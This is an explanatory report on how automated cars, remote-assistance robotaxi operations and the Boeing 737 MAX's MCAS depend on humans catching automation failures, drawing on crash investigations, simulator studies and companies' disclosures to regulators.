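A monitoring system can detect that the driver has stopped watching the road, but its alerts may not bring the driver back. Engineers have four main ways to deal with this. They can design the car to stop, to operate only where it shouldn't need help, to leave the driving to the human and step in only when necessary, or to work without a human fallback.

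### Where the car should stop

A minimal risk stop requires nothing of the driver, who may be asleep or unconscious, but it relies on the drivers behind to notice a car stopping for no visible reason. Stopping in a safer place makes this easier for them, but the car needs more of its systems working to get there.

| Where the car stops | What must still work | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In its lane | Brakes, and enough sensing and steering to follow the lane | Traffic behind runs into it |
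| On the hard shoulder | All of that, plus sensors to the side and rear, and a way to tell that there is a usable shoulder | It hits someone while changing lanes, or the shoulder is blocked |
| At a chosen place, such as a lay-by or the next exit | Almost the whole driving system, plus a map | The fault gets worse on the way |

In an ordinary car, a driver who loses power assistance can push the brake pedal harder. A car that has to stop without a driver needs a second powered way to brake, with its own electricity supply. To reach the shoulder reliably, it also needs a second way to steer. These backups must keep working until the car stops. A car travelling at 80 km/h can stop in its lane in under 6 seconds if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, but at that speed it would take more than two minutes to reach an exit 3 kilometres away.

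The best place to stop also depends on why the car is stopping. If the driver has fainted but the car is working properly, there is little reason to stop in a live lane when there is a shoulder. Searching for a lay-by could be more dangerous than braking at once if the forward camera has failed. UN Regulation 157 partly reflects this by allowing speeds above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the stop.

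Level 2 cars may also slow or stop by themselves. If the driver remains inattentive, Ford's system finally brakes the car to 10 km/h. On a motorway, a driver coming up behind at 70 mph (113 km/h) would close on that car at about 103 km/h, almost as fast as if it were parked.

The longer a car stands in a live lane, the more likely it is to be hit. To take invented figures, suppose a car stops for ten minutes in a lane that carries 600 vehicles an hour, and 999 drivers in 1,000 avoid it. About 100 vehicles will come up behind it, and the chance that one of them hits it is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or nearly 10 per cent. If the car can move off after two minutes, the chance falls to 2 per cent. In practice, the first few drivers to brake may slow everyone behind them, which would lower the risk. But the people who died in San Antonio and Philadelphia were all in or beside cars stopped in live lanes.

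### Two Teslas standing in live lanes

At about 9:25 p.m. on 6 October 2025, a Tesla Model 3 was standing in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. A lorry driver tried to avoid it, but the lorry clipped its rear, hit the guardrail and overturned. The impact pushed the Tesla into a second lorry, and the Tesla's 43-year-old driver died. The Florida Highway Patrol could not explain why he had stopped, according to Fox 35 Orlando's *1 dead after crash between 2 tractor trailers, Tesla on I-4* (2025).

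Another Model 3 stopped on a motorway in Mesa, Arizona, just after 3 a.m. on 31 October. A Ford pickup hit it from behind, and its driver also died (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

News reports of the Florida crash did not mention automation. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* later matched the crash to a report Tesla had filed with NHTSA, based on the place, model, month and a time within minutes of the one police gave. The match looks sound, but it is Electrek's inference.

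The filing lists the car's speed as 0 mph and its driver assistance as "Verified Engaged". Tesla withheld the description of the crash, the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area, calling them confidential business information. It withheld the same details about the Mesa crash, according to Popa.

The public records therefore do not establish that the automation stopped either car. The automation may have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, a fault for which NHTSA has investigated Tesla. Electrek raises the possibility that the driver in the Florida crash had a medical emergency and the system was holding the car. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a driver might also have stopped the car himself shortly before the collision.

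Each explanation calls for a different remedy. If the car braked for nothing, Tesla needs to improve its perception software, and an alert driver could have pressed the accelerator and driven on. If the driver was unconscious, the system may have worked as designed, and the mistake was designing it to stop in a live lane. Tesla's data would probably show which explanation is right.

European regulators have also kept information about Tesla's system from the public. In April 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system, under UN Regulation 171. Popa reports that the authority sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, and that an EU-wide vote was due in October. Tesla has a legitimate interest in protecting its software from competitors, but that seems a weaker reason to keep secret how a car responds to an unresponsive driver,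 because everyone driving behind the car depends on that response.

### Keeping the system to roads and speeds it can handle

If engineers can't make a system work everywhere, they can prevent people from using it where it doesn't. Ford allows hands-free driving only on motorways that it has mapped in detail and whose lanes and bends are within set limits. The NTSB called this a beneficial safeguard because the car enforces it. In the Tesla crashes the NTSB had investigated earlier, drivers had to follow the manual's limits on where to use the system themselves.

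However, a Ford driver can easily leave the restricted hands-free mode by accelerating past 80 mph, which automatically switches BlueCruise to its hands-on mode. That mode works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph (182 km/h). The NTSB called 113 mph "clearly excessive", since it is far beyond the speeds at which anyone expects emergency braking to work.

Ford's cars also have a function that reads the speed limit from signs and the map and adjusts the cruising speed to match. Drivers can use BlueCruise without it, and they can set it to allow up to 20 mph over the limit. In the Philadelphia crash, the car was travelling at 72.4 mph in a 45 mph zone, so the NTSB inferred that the function was off. Even at its highest setting, it would have held the car to 65 mph. A car's kinetic energy rises with the square of its speed, so the car would have had about 81 per cent as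 much energy at 65 mph as it had at 72.4 mph, and about 39 per cent as much at 45 mph.

Drivers could also switch off automatic emergency braking and keep using BlueCruise. Neither driver had done so, but the NTSB objected that this option removes a layer of protection when people may be paying less attention. It recommended that Ford require emergency braking to be on whenever BlueCruise is, and set speed tolerances to suit the road, the traffic and the system's abilities. It also asked the US transport department for guidelines on Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. The department had published four versions of its automated vehicle policy, but they covered only Level 3 and above.

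These changes are sensible, but they would have made little difference in San Antonio. The car was travelling about 5 mph over the limit on a straight, dry, lit motorway of the kind Ford had approved. Ford can use a map to exclude difficult junctions, but that doesn't protect against a car that stopped a few minutes earlier.

A lower speed cap might have helped more. If Ford had limited hands-free driving to 65 mph, the cruise control could at least have slowed for stationary cars, provided the sensors detected them. But on a 70 mph road, owners would have been slower than much of the traffic, and some would have chosen another make. Since 2024, Euro NCAP has instead tested how adaptive cruise control responds to a stationary vehicle at speeds up to 130 km/h, which encourages carmakers to improve what the car can do at motorway speed.

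### Letting the human drive and the machine back up

At Level 2, the machine drives and the human is the backup, the job Bainbridge thought people did worst. Some researchers have tried swapping the roles, so that the human drives and the car takes over only if the human stops paying attention.

Cabrall, Stapel and colleagues (2020), in *Redesigning Today's Driving Automation Toward Adaptive Backup Control*, tested this on 91 students at Delft University of Technology in a desktop simulator. Some drove without automation, and others supervised a self-driving car with either a hand on the wheel or both hands off. The rest drove a car with a backup that took over the steering and gradually slowed the car when an eye tracker detected that they had looked away for 3 seconds. In one version, the backup did so only if the car was also about to leave the road or hit something.

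Everyone also had to repeat numbers that appeared on a laptop beside the screen. Each drive lasted less than three minutes, with a fallen tree in the road after about one minute and a stalled motorcycle after about two. The self-driving car would drive straight into both without any warning. Two participants' results were unusable, which leaves these totals:

| Who was driving | Encounters with an obstacle | Driver did not try to avoid it | Collisions |
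|---|---|---|---|
| The car, with the human's hands off the wheel | 26 | 12 | Not reported |
| The car, with the human's hand on the wheel | 26 | 4 | Not reported |
| The human, with a backup | 102 | 3 | 45 |
| The human alone | 24 | 0 | 0 |

People who supervised the car failed to respond in 16 of 52 encounters (31 per cent), compared with 3 per cent for those who had a backup. They were also classed as visually distracted for 75 per cent of the drive, compared with 54 per cent for drivers with a backup and 53 per cent for people driving alone. On these measures the reversal worked, because drivers with a backup remained about as attentive as people driving alone.

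But drivers with the automation hit the obstacle in 45 of 102 encounters, while people without any automation never did. Cabrall and colleagues attribute 18 of these collisions to faults in their own setup of the system, such as the automation keeping control when the driver was attentive. In another 19, the driver tried to avoid the obstacle but couldn't get control back from the automation.

An engineer could fix the first group before selling such a car, but the second is inherent in the design, because a backup that takes control has to return it, sometimes within two seconds. The experiment therefore shows that reversing the roles can keep people driving, but not that the result is safer than an ordinary car. The figures for non-responses are also not quite comparable, since the researchers used steering and brake records for the supervisors but an observer's notes for drivers with a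 backup.

Participants were more satisfied with the version that took account of the road as well as their eye movements. It took control for 17 per cent of the drive, while the version that responded to eye movements alone did so for 56 per cent and kept slowing the car down. But 33 of the 45 collisions happened with the version participants preferred. Faults in the simulator may explain much of this difference, so a better experiment is needed to show whether the less intrusive version can be safe.

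Cabrall and colleagues also tried hiding the backup from drivers, reasoning that people can't over-rely on a system they don't know about. Hiding it made no measurable difference. In a real car, owners would probably soon discover the backup when the steering wheel moved by itself. They also have a good claim to know that their car may take control from them.

### Steering together or taking turns

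The collisions in Delft happened partly because control switched between the driver and the car, an arrangement engineers call traded control. In shared control, both steer at once. The car applies forces to the steering wheel, and the driver can follow them or push against them without switching the system off.

de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, published a debate that they had held in front of students for ten years. Abbink argued for shared control whenever the driver remains responsible. A driver who feels the car's intentions through the wheel can learn its limits and notice quickly when it stops helping. He cited a simulator study in which the automation failed silently just before a bend. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed in their lane, while all those who had been letting the car steer left the road.

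De Winter replied that such a failure just before a bend must be very rare, and that shared control offers little benefit the rest of the time. In one study, drivers strayed 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane on average with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. They also drove faster with it, at 113 km/h instead of 106. If the car starts to change lanes when the driver doesn't want to, the two will steer against each other.

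He also used an experiment on emergency steering by Bhardwaj and colleagues to estimate what happens if the automation is right in 99 per cent of emergencies and steers into danger in the other 1 per cent. Out of 1,000 emergencies, he calculated the following number of collisions:

- 10 if the automation takes over completely
- 55 if it shares control and pushes the wheel hard
- 228 if it shares control and pushes gently.

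On these figures, the driver's input makes outcomes worse, because a frightened driver can prevent the car from making the right manoeuvre. But the calculation starts with 1,000 genuine emergencies and includes no false alarms. A real system would sometimes detect an emergency where there was none, and a driver who could resist the car's manoeuvre would then be valuable. If false alarms were frequent enough, the result could reverse.

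Petermeijer, who judged the debate, proposed basing the choice on the type of road. On a simple motorway, the car can warn the driver well in advance, so taking turns is safe enough. In a city, nobody knows how much warning the car can give, so the driver should keep steering. This is a reasonable compromise, though the graph that de Winter and colleagues use to illustrate it is hypothetical. Drivers can also have their hands on the wheel while thinking about something else, and Petermeijer pointed out that there was little evidence for Abbink's central claim that physical involvement keeps people mentally involved.

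Tests of whether keeping hands on the wheel helps drivers respond have given mixed results. In Delft, only 2 of the 13 supervisors with a hand on the wheel failed to respond to the fallen tree, compared with 10 of the 13 whose hands were off, but two in each group failed to respond to the second obstacle. In the Volvo tests, holding the wheel made no measurable difference. BlueCruise stays on when drivers make small steering corrections, but this helps only if they choose to steer. The San Antonio driver wasn't touching the wheel, and the Philadelphia driver appeared to be resting her forearms on it, according to the NTSB.

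### Doing without a human fallback

In 2012, Google lent self-driving Lexus cars to employees for their motorway commutes, told them to watch the road at all times and filmed them. One turned round to look for a laptop on the back seat while the car was travelling at about 65 mph. John Krafcik, who later ran the project, said that others had napped or put on make-up. Google stopped developing a product that relied on a supervising driver, and in 2014 it unveiled a prototype without a steering wheel or pedals. The project became Waymo, which runs driverless taxis.

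These anecdotes come from a company defending its own strategy, and they do not show how often employees stopped watching. They are still informative because employees stopped watching even though they knew that the software was unfinished and that Google was recording them.

De Winter argues for introducing automation more gradually. Cruise control at first controlled only speed, later versions could also stop the car, and some cars can now drive themselves on certain motorways. In his view, investigators should study the crashes along the way, as they do in aviation, and engineers should remove the causes one by one. Holding automation back also has a downside, because about 1.35 million people die on the world's roads each year. Carmakers could add that supervised systems bring in money and data long before a driverless car is ready.

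Abbink was less optimistic about how quickly this would lead to a car that needs no driver. De Winter and colleagues report his example of an aircraft that took off, flew and landed automatically in 1947, although airliners still carry two pilots. If he is right, drivers may have to supervise automated cars for decades.

Waymo is also expanding gradually, but by place. It starts with a few streets where the car can manage alone, then adds more. This avoids the stage at which a private driver has to supervise, but most people have to wait years for the technology. Insurance researchers compared Waymo's taxis with human drivers, and their results suggest that the approach can work well where the taxis operate.

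A design without a fallback driver still relies on other people. If a driverless taxi stops in a lane of moving traffic, other drivers have to avoid it, and when these cars get stuck, people advise them remotely.

### Why few people can buy a Level 3 car

Level 3 cars fall between supervised and driverless cars, and some researchers have argued that manufacturers should skip this level. Few carmakers have sold Level 3 cars, and only for a narrow range of conditions.

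Honda leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan from 2021. According to de Winter and colleagues, Mercedes-Benz won approval that year for a system that drives on certain motorway sections at up to 60 km/h and issues takeover requests 10 seconds in advance. Mercedes-Benz later raised the system's speed limit to 95 km/h in Germany, and BMW introduced a Level 3 system in 2024.

In January 2026, Mercedes said its revised S-Class would not offer Level 3 for the time being, and BMW reportedly planned to drop it from the revised 7 Series. Stellantis had reportedly shelved its own system in 2025. The reasons given were weak demand and high costs. A Level 3 car needs backup brakes and steering so that it can keep control while the driver gets ready to take over. In return for the extra cost, the buyer could do things like read messages in a motorway traffic jam. A good Level 2 system costs less and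 works on far more roads.

Other companies were still moving towards Level 3. In December 2025, Chinese regulators approved two models for Level 3 use on designated roads. GM and Ford have announced systems for 2028 that let the driver look away, though these plans may change. Meanwhile, because of the European retreat from Level 3, buyers who might have had a car that monitors the road for them are instead getting more capable Level 2 systems, which still depend on their attention.

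### When the car obeys a mistaken human

All these designs deal with a human who does too little, but a human can also give the car a dangerous command. At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 reached the end of a residential street in Katy, Texas, where traffic has to turn right. The car, travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone, went straight on and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, who was inside.

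The driver had Full Self-Driving (Supervised) on, but data from the car showed that he overrode it before the crash by pressing the accelerator to 100 per cent, according to NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026). A Tesla executive had already given the same account and said the pedal was still pressed after the crash, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Fortune (2026) said the finding suggested that the software was not to blame.

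The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reports that the driver told police he had passed out, and that his phone contained searches such as "Tesla FSD too timid". Prosecutors charged him with manslaughter, and Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, and the pedal data do not show why he pressed the accelerator. He may have wanted to go faster, mistaken the accelerator for the brake, or passed out with his foot on the pedal.

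Whatever the reason, the car carried out a command that no careful driver would give on that street. Carmakers already have ways to limit such commands. The NTSB describes speed assistance systems that make the accelerator harder to press above the speed limit, and others that prevent the car from exceeding it. A cap 20 mph above the limit would have roughly halved the energy of the crash in Katy, and a cap 10 mph above it would have cut the energy by about two-thirds. De Winter notes that high-speed trains and nuclear power plants already exclude their operators from control in some critical situations.

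The main argument against such limits is that the human is sometimes right. A driver may need to accelerate hard to get off a level crossing or out of the way of a lorry. If a car brakes for nothing and stops in a live lane, accelerating may be the driver's quickest way out. The Delft students who couldn't get control back show what can happen when a system keeps control for too long. Such limits also raise a problem of fairness, because the law generally treats a Level 2 driver as responsible for the car, and it would be odd to hold people responsible for a car that overrides their commands.

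These objections are much stronger against a car that resists steering or braking than against one that limits its top speed. A driver leaving a level crossing needs to accelerate quickly from a standstill, but does not need to reach 70 mph on a 30 mph street. A speed cap could allow that acceleration while still preventing the speeding.

A stiffer pedal would be easier to accept than a cap, because a determined driver could still push through it. But someone who has mistaken the accelerator for the brake will push harder when the car fails to slow down, so a cap would protect better against that error. A cap works poorly, however, when the car has the wrong speed limit. Ford's map gave the limit at the Philadelphia crash site as 55 mph when the posted limit was 45. The car's figure can also be too low. If a car on a 70 mph motorway registered the limit as 30, a cap 20 mph above that would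 hold it to 50 and make it a hazard to the traffic behind. Engineers could reduce this risk by applying the cap only when the camera and the map give the same limit.

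## Remote helpers for driverless cars

A driverless taxi has nobody behind the wheel to take over, but when its software has low confidence in a decision, it can send a question to a person in an office hundreds or thousands of miles away. Its designers then rely on that person to answer correctly and promptly, and on the connection to work. Waymo's taxis have had problems with this remote help in Austin and San Francisco.

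### Advising the car and driving it

In remote assistance, a person answers a question or suggests a path while the car keeps doing the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates from a distance. A remote driver needs live video with almost no delay, whereas an assistant can take several seconds to respond if the car is safe in the meantime.

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven American operators how they use remote staff, and most said the staff only assist the vehicles. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, wrote that remote staff cannot drive Aurora's lorries, which follow their suggestions only if the lorries can find a safe way to do so.

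Tesla, by contrast, told Markey that its staff may drive a robotaxi as a last resort, starting from a standstill and going no faster than 10 mph (16 km/h). Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained employee prompt a car stopped in the lane next to a fast road's shoulder to creep forward onto the shoulder at 2 mph. Waymo said it had never used the tool outside training.

The boundary is less sharp than the two terms imply. A helper who suggests a path strongly influences where the car goes, even though the car decides whether and how to follow it.

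### One request from start to finish

Suppose a Waymo taxi comes up behind a lorry in a narrow street and can't tell whether it is parked or about to move. Going by Waymo's reply to Markey, the request would work roughly like this:

1. The car sends a request, and Waymo's system matches it with an available helper who is certified to answer that kind of question.
2. The car stays in control and keeps working on the problem.
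3. If the car hasn't resolved the question by itself, the helper reviews the scene and sends an answer or a suggested path.
4. The car checks a suggested path against what its sensors detect, then follows, delays or rejects it.
5. The helper returns to a pool and takes the next request, which may come from any car.

Waymo says its remote helpers answer a car's request in "a matter of seconds" on average, and that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone replies. In one of its examples, a car waited to follow a suggested route because a cyclist was about to cross it.

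Waymo's remote helpers respond to requests from the car and don't have to watch an uneventful road for hours, which avoids much of the vigilance problem that Bainbridge described. But this works only if the car detects that it needs help. If the software mistakes a school bus loading children for an ordinary parked bus, the car won't send a request and nobody will correct the error.

### A wrong answer in Austin

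Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is displaying its stop signals. By December 2025, a few months into the school year, Waymo's cars had broken this rule at least 19 times, according to Texas officials cited in The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo issued a recall that month to update the software of 3,067 cars.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car went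 by, and a helper in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and a car behind it followed. There was no crash, and nobody was hurt.

The Waymo had stopped, as the law required, and drove on only after a person gave it a wrong answer. On the facts published so far, the human backup made the car's behaviour worse. Five human drivers made the same illegal manoeuvre that morning, so the car can hardly be called unusually dangerous for making it.

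The NTSB has not determined the probable cause or said what the helper could see. Markey's office has asked whether the helper had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had given the helper an outdated picture. The helper was in Michigan, so overseas staffing was not the problem. A split-second delay is also an unlikely explanation, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove past.

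The problem continued after January. According to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026), a Waymo illegally passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

### Too few helpers in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send a request for a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was new, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

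Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service, that a car that asks for help at a junction waits there until a remote helper deals with the request. The first traffic lights failed around noon but caused the cars little trouble. At about 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual level and helpers took longer to answer, which left some cars standing at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

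Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, so most crossings went well. But between noon and 11 p.m., the 829 cars that drove in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, nearly two per car. Ordinary congestion caused some of these stops. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA, 2026) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

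The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96 per cent of the stops. SFCTA reported that people had to retrieve the car after the other 63. It also reported that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved and spent 53 minutes on hold during one call, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

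An invented example shows how quickly a shortage of helpers can develop. Suppose 1,000 cars each make one request an hour, and each request takes a helper two minutes. That is 2,000 minutes of work every hour, enough to keep

2,000 ÷ 60 ≈ 33

helpers busy on average. The company needs a few more than that, because requests don't arrive at even intervals. If they arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of more than two minutes with 34 helpers, but only a few seconds with 40.

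Now suppose the power fails and every car needs help ten times an hour. The company would need about 333 helpers, but has 50 on duty. Together they can answer 1,500 requests an hour, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer only once every 40 minutes. With enough helpers, a car would alternate between four minutes of driving and two minutes of getting help. With 50 helpers, it also waits 34 minutes for each answer, so at any moment about 850 of the 1,000 cars are standing still in the queue.

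A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking others. A remote helper may then have to free the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Philip Koopman, an expert on automated driving at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo could have taken cars off the road sooner, since almost an hour passed between the surge in requests and the suspension. But its engineers had designed the cars to wait for a helper's answer, which is why the number of helpers mattered so much.

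Waymo has since added an alert for surges in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having a blackout, so that cars there send fewer requests. This is better than employing hundreds of extra helpers who would have little to do on a normal day. However, an earthquake or flood may prompt requests that the engineers did not anticipate. Zoox's reply to Markey describes a more general safeguard, reducing the number of available taxis if its helpers become too busy.

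### A slow or lost connection

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks. A Waymo spokesperson said the effect on "local connectivity" had delayed some answers, according to LightSource. When Waymo explained the stops to its regulator a month later, it attributed the slow answers to the number of requests and did not mention the network, so the connection may have been only a minor cause. But the same event can increase the number of requests and make them harder to answer, so a company can't treat the two as independent risks.

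Even a working connection has some delay, or latency. Research cited in *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) suggests that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At Tesla's limit of 10 mph, a car moves about 1.3 metres in that time, which could be enough to hit someone stepping off a kerb. At 65 mph, it would move almost 9 metres.

For remote assistance, the total time until the answer arrives usually matters more than the network delay. In the San Francisco queue, cars stood for minutes. Waymo's median one-way delay is 150 milliseconds from its American centres and 250 milliseconds from those abroad. That difference matters little to a stationary car waiting several seconds for a person to read its question, though Markey's office treats it as a safety concern.

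Most of the companies say their cars will stop safely on their own if the connection fails completely. Waymo says its cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over.

### What the companies have disclosed

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of its helpers work overseas, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026). The companies' replies to Markey and his office's follow-up questions provide more detail:

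| Company | Where its helpers work | Reported one-way delay |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100 to 140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad |
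| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

Waymo has about 70 helpers on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. About half work in the Philippines. The staff who handle the most complex cases, such as collisions, are all in the United States.

This ratio rules out the idea that someone is secretly driving each car. Human Progress (2026) goes further and argues that the cars handle the vast majority of situations without human input, but the ratio is also consistent with frequent help. If each answer took 30 seconds, 70 helpers could give 8,400 answers an hour. Waymo's cars cover more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, so the helpers could give one answer for about every three miles driven. The actual rate may be far lower, but Waymo hasn't published it.

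None of the seven companies told Markey how often their cars request remote help, though Waymo said requests per mile had fallen, and Motional said unusual stationary obstacles now accounted for about 6 per cent of its remote interactions, down from 90 per cent in 2022. Waymo called its ratios of helpers to cars a trade secret. It again declined to give a ratio at a city hearing about the power cut, according to SFCTA.

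Waymo also objected that the raw number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because a car may ask for help even when it could confidently proceed. That objection is fair, but the public needs the number to judge how much harm wrong answers could do. In the invented fleet of 1,000 cars, helpers would answer 24,000 requests over a full day. If one answer in 10,000 were wrong, there would be two or three wrong answers every day. It would also help to know how many requests leave a car unable to continue until someone replies, and how long those cars wait in the busiest hour of the year.

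### Rules for remote staff

The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new state rules on 28 April. The rules define a remote driver as someone who performs any part of the driving in real time from outside the driver's seat, and a remote assistant as someone who gives the car advice or revised goals. According to the California State Assembly, both need a driving licence and training, and must be able to immobilise the car and follow instructions from emergency services.

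A foreign licence counts, so Waymo can keep using its helpers in the Philippines. Markey's office argues that people who influence cars on American roads should generally hold a US licence. Helpers need to know American road rules, but a licence is weak evidence that they can recognise a school bus's signals on a screen. A test using recorded scenes would be more relevant, and Waymo already trains its helpers with such recordings.

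Since July, companies in California have also had to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds, a rule that responds to the 53-minute wait. The California State Assembly's summary includes no time limit for answering the cars and no minimum number of helpers per car.

Companies must now report each time a car is immobilised in a traffic lane, including whether it blocked emergency vehicles and whether several of their cars were stuck at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away. More than 1,500 long stops in San Francisco ended with the car driving on, so they would not have counted, even if the car had held up traffic for ten minutes while it waited for an answer. The Public Utilities Commission collects figures on stops of two minutes or more, but Waymo released its figures for the power cut voluntarily and still claims confidentiality for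 its regular reports.

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said the power cut showed the need to regulate it, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). In March 2026, Markey asked NHTSA to investigate and said he was working on a bill covering helpers' location and qualifications, latency, and reporting. China long required about one remote safety operator for every three cars, according to Human Progress, but has since loosened the rule. A fixed ratio guarantees some spare capacity but does not account for how often a particular company's cars need help.

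### Whether the car can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. This is a good defence against collisions. If a helper suggests a path and a cyclist rides into it, the car can detect the cyclist and wait. A crash would then require both a mistake by the helper and a failure by the car.

The defence is much weaker when the helper supplies a fact that the car doesn't have. In Austin, the car's software sent the helper a question because it could not determine with confidence whether the bus's signals were active. For the same reason, it could not reliably detect that the helper's answer, "No", was wrong.

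Engineers could instead require more confirmation before the car acts on some answers than on others. If a helper wrongly says that a bus is loading children, the car loses a minute or so, but if the helper wrongly says that it isn't, the car may hit a child. After a "No", the car could therefore wait until the bus moves off or a second helper confirms the answer. The second check would add to the helpers' queue, and both helpers could misread the same poor picture, but the car would need a second check for only a small share of its questions.

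In San Francisco, the answers came late, so being able to reject wrong ones did not help. Aurora told Markey that its lorries should remain safe even if nobody answers, for instance by pulling off the motorway. Waymo's cars waited at junctions instead, which may have been safe for their passengers but not for people who needed the ambulance or the fire crews that the cars delayed.

The assurance could also make helpers less careful. Someone who believes that the car will reject a dangerous answer has less reason to check the picture carefully, while the car's designers are relying on that person to answer correctly. There is no evidence that the helper in Novi thought this way. Waymo could measure how common such mistakes are by mixing recorded scenes with known answers into helpers' ordinary work, and it could publish the error rate without revealing how its software works.

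## The same failure in aircraft and software agents

Aircraft designers also rely on people to handle the automation's mistakes, and airline pilots are much better prepared for this than drivers. They train for emergencies, fly in pairs and usually have minutes to respond. But two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months after their pilots did not respond to a fault as Boeing had assumed they would. Developers of software agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on a user's computer, make a similar assumption when they have an agent ask for approval before it acts.

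### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they tended to push its nose up when it was already flying at a steep angle to the oncoming air. If this angle, called the angle of attack, gets too large, the wings stall and lose lift. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal part of the tail. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, MCAS also kept the handling so close to that of older 737s that their pilots needed no simulator training to fly the MAX.

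MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. Pilots could stop MCAS with the trim switches on the control wheel, which also move the tail, but five seconds later MCAS would push the nose down again if the sensor still showed a high angle. With a faulty sensor, this could repeat indefinitely.

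The original version could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, a year before the aircraft was certified, Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees so that MCAS would also work at low speeds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) compares the 737 MAX's MCAS with the one on Boeing's military tanker. The tanker's version used two sensors and moved the tail only once per activation, and pilots could override it by pulling back on the control column.

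### Three seconds to respond

According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), Boeing expected that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and counter it with the ordinary controls, without exceptional skill or strength. It also expected them to immediately trim the aircraft to relieve the force on the column, and to follow memorised procedures. The relevant procedure, for a "runaway stabilizer", includes flipping two cut-out switches that disconnect the electric motor from the tail.

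According to KNKT, Boeing followed guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, that pilots would respond within 3 seconds. The House committee's figure is 4 seconds, perhaps because it includes a second to recognise the problem. MCAS would tilt the tail by 0.81 degrees in 3 seconds and by the full 2.5 degrees in just over 9.

Boeing expected pilots to respond promptly, so it rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". As with controllability in cars, expecting the human to cope lowered the safety standard the system had to meet. The "major" rating let Boeing skip a more rigorous analysis that KNKT thought could have exposed the dependence on one sensor.

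Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, but it moved the tail by only 0.6 degrees and never simulated a faulty sensor. Its engineers and test pilots also discussed repeated activations and decided these were no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim the aircraft back each time.

Boeing had evidence against the assumption in 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator session and called the condition "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in six internal reports but never told its customers or the FAA, according to CBS News. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure also cites an international review that found no studies supporting the FAA's guidance on response times.

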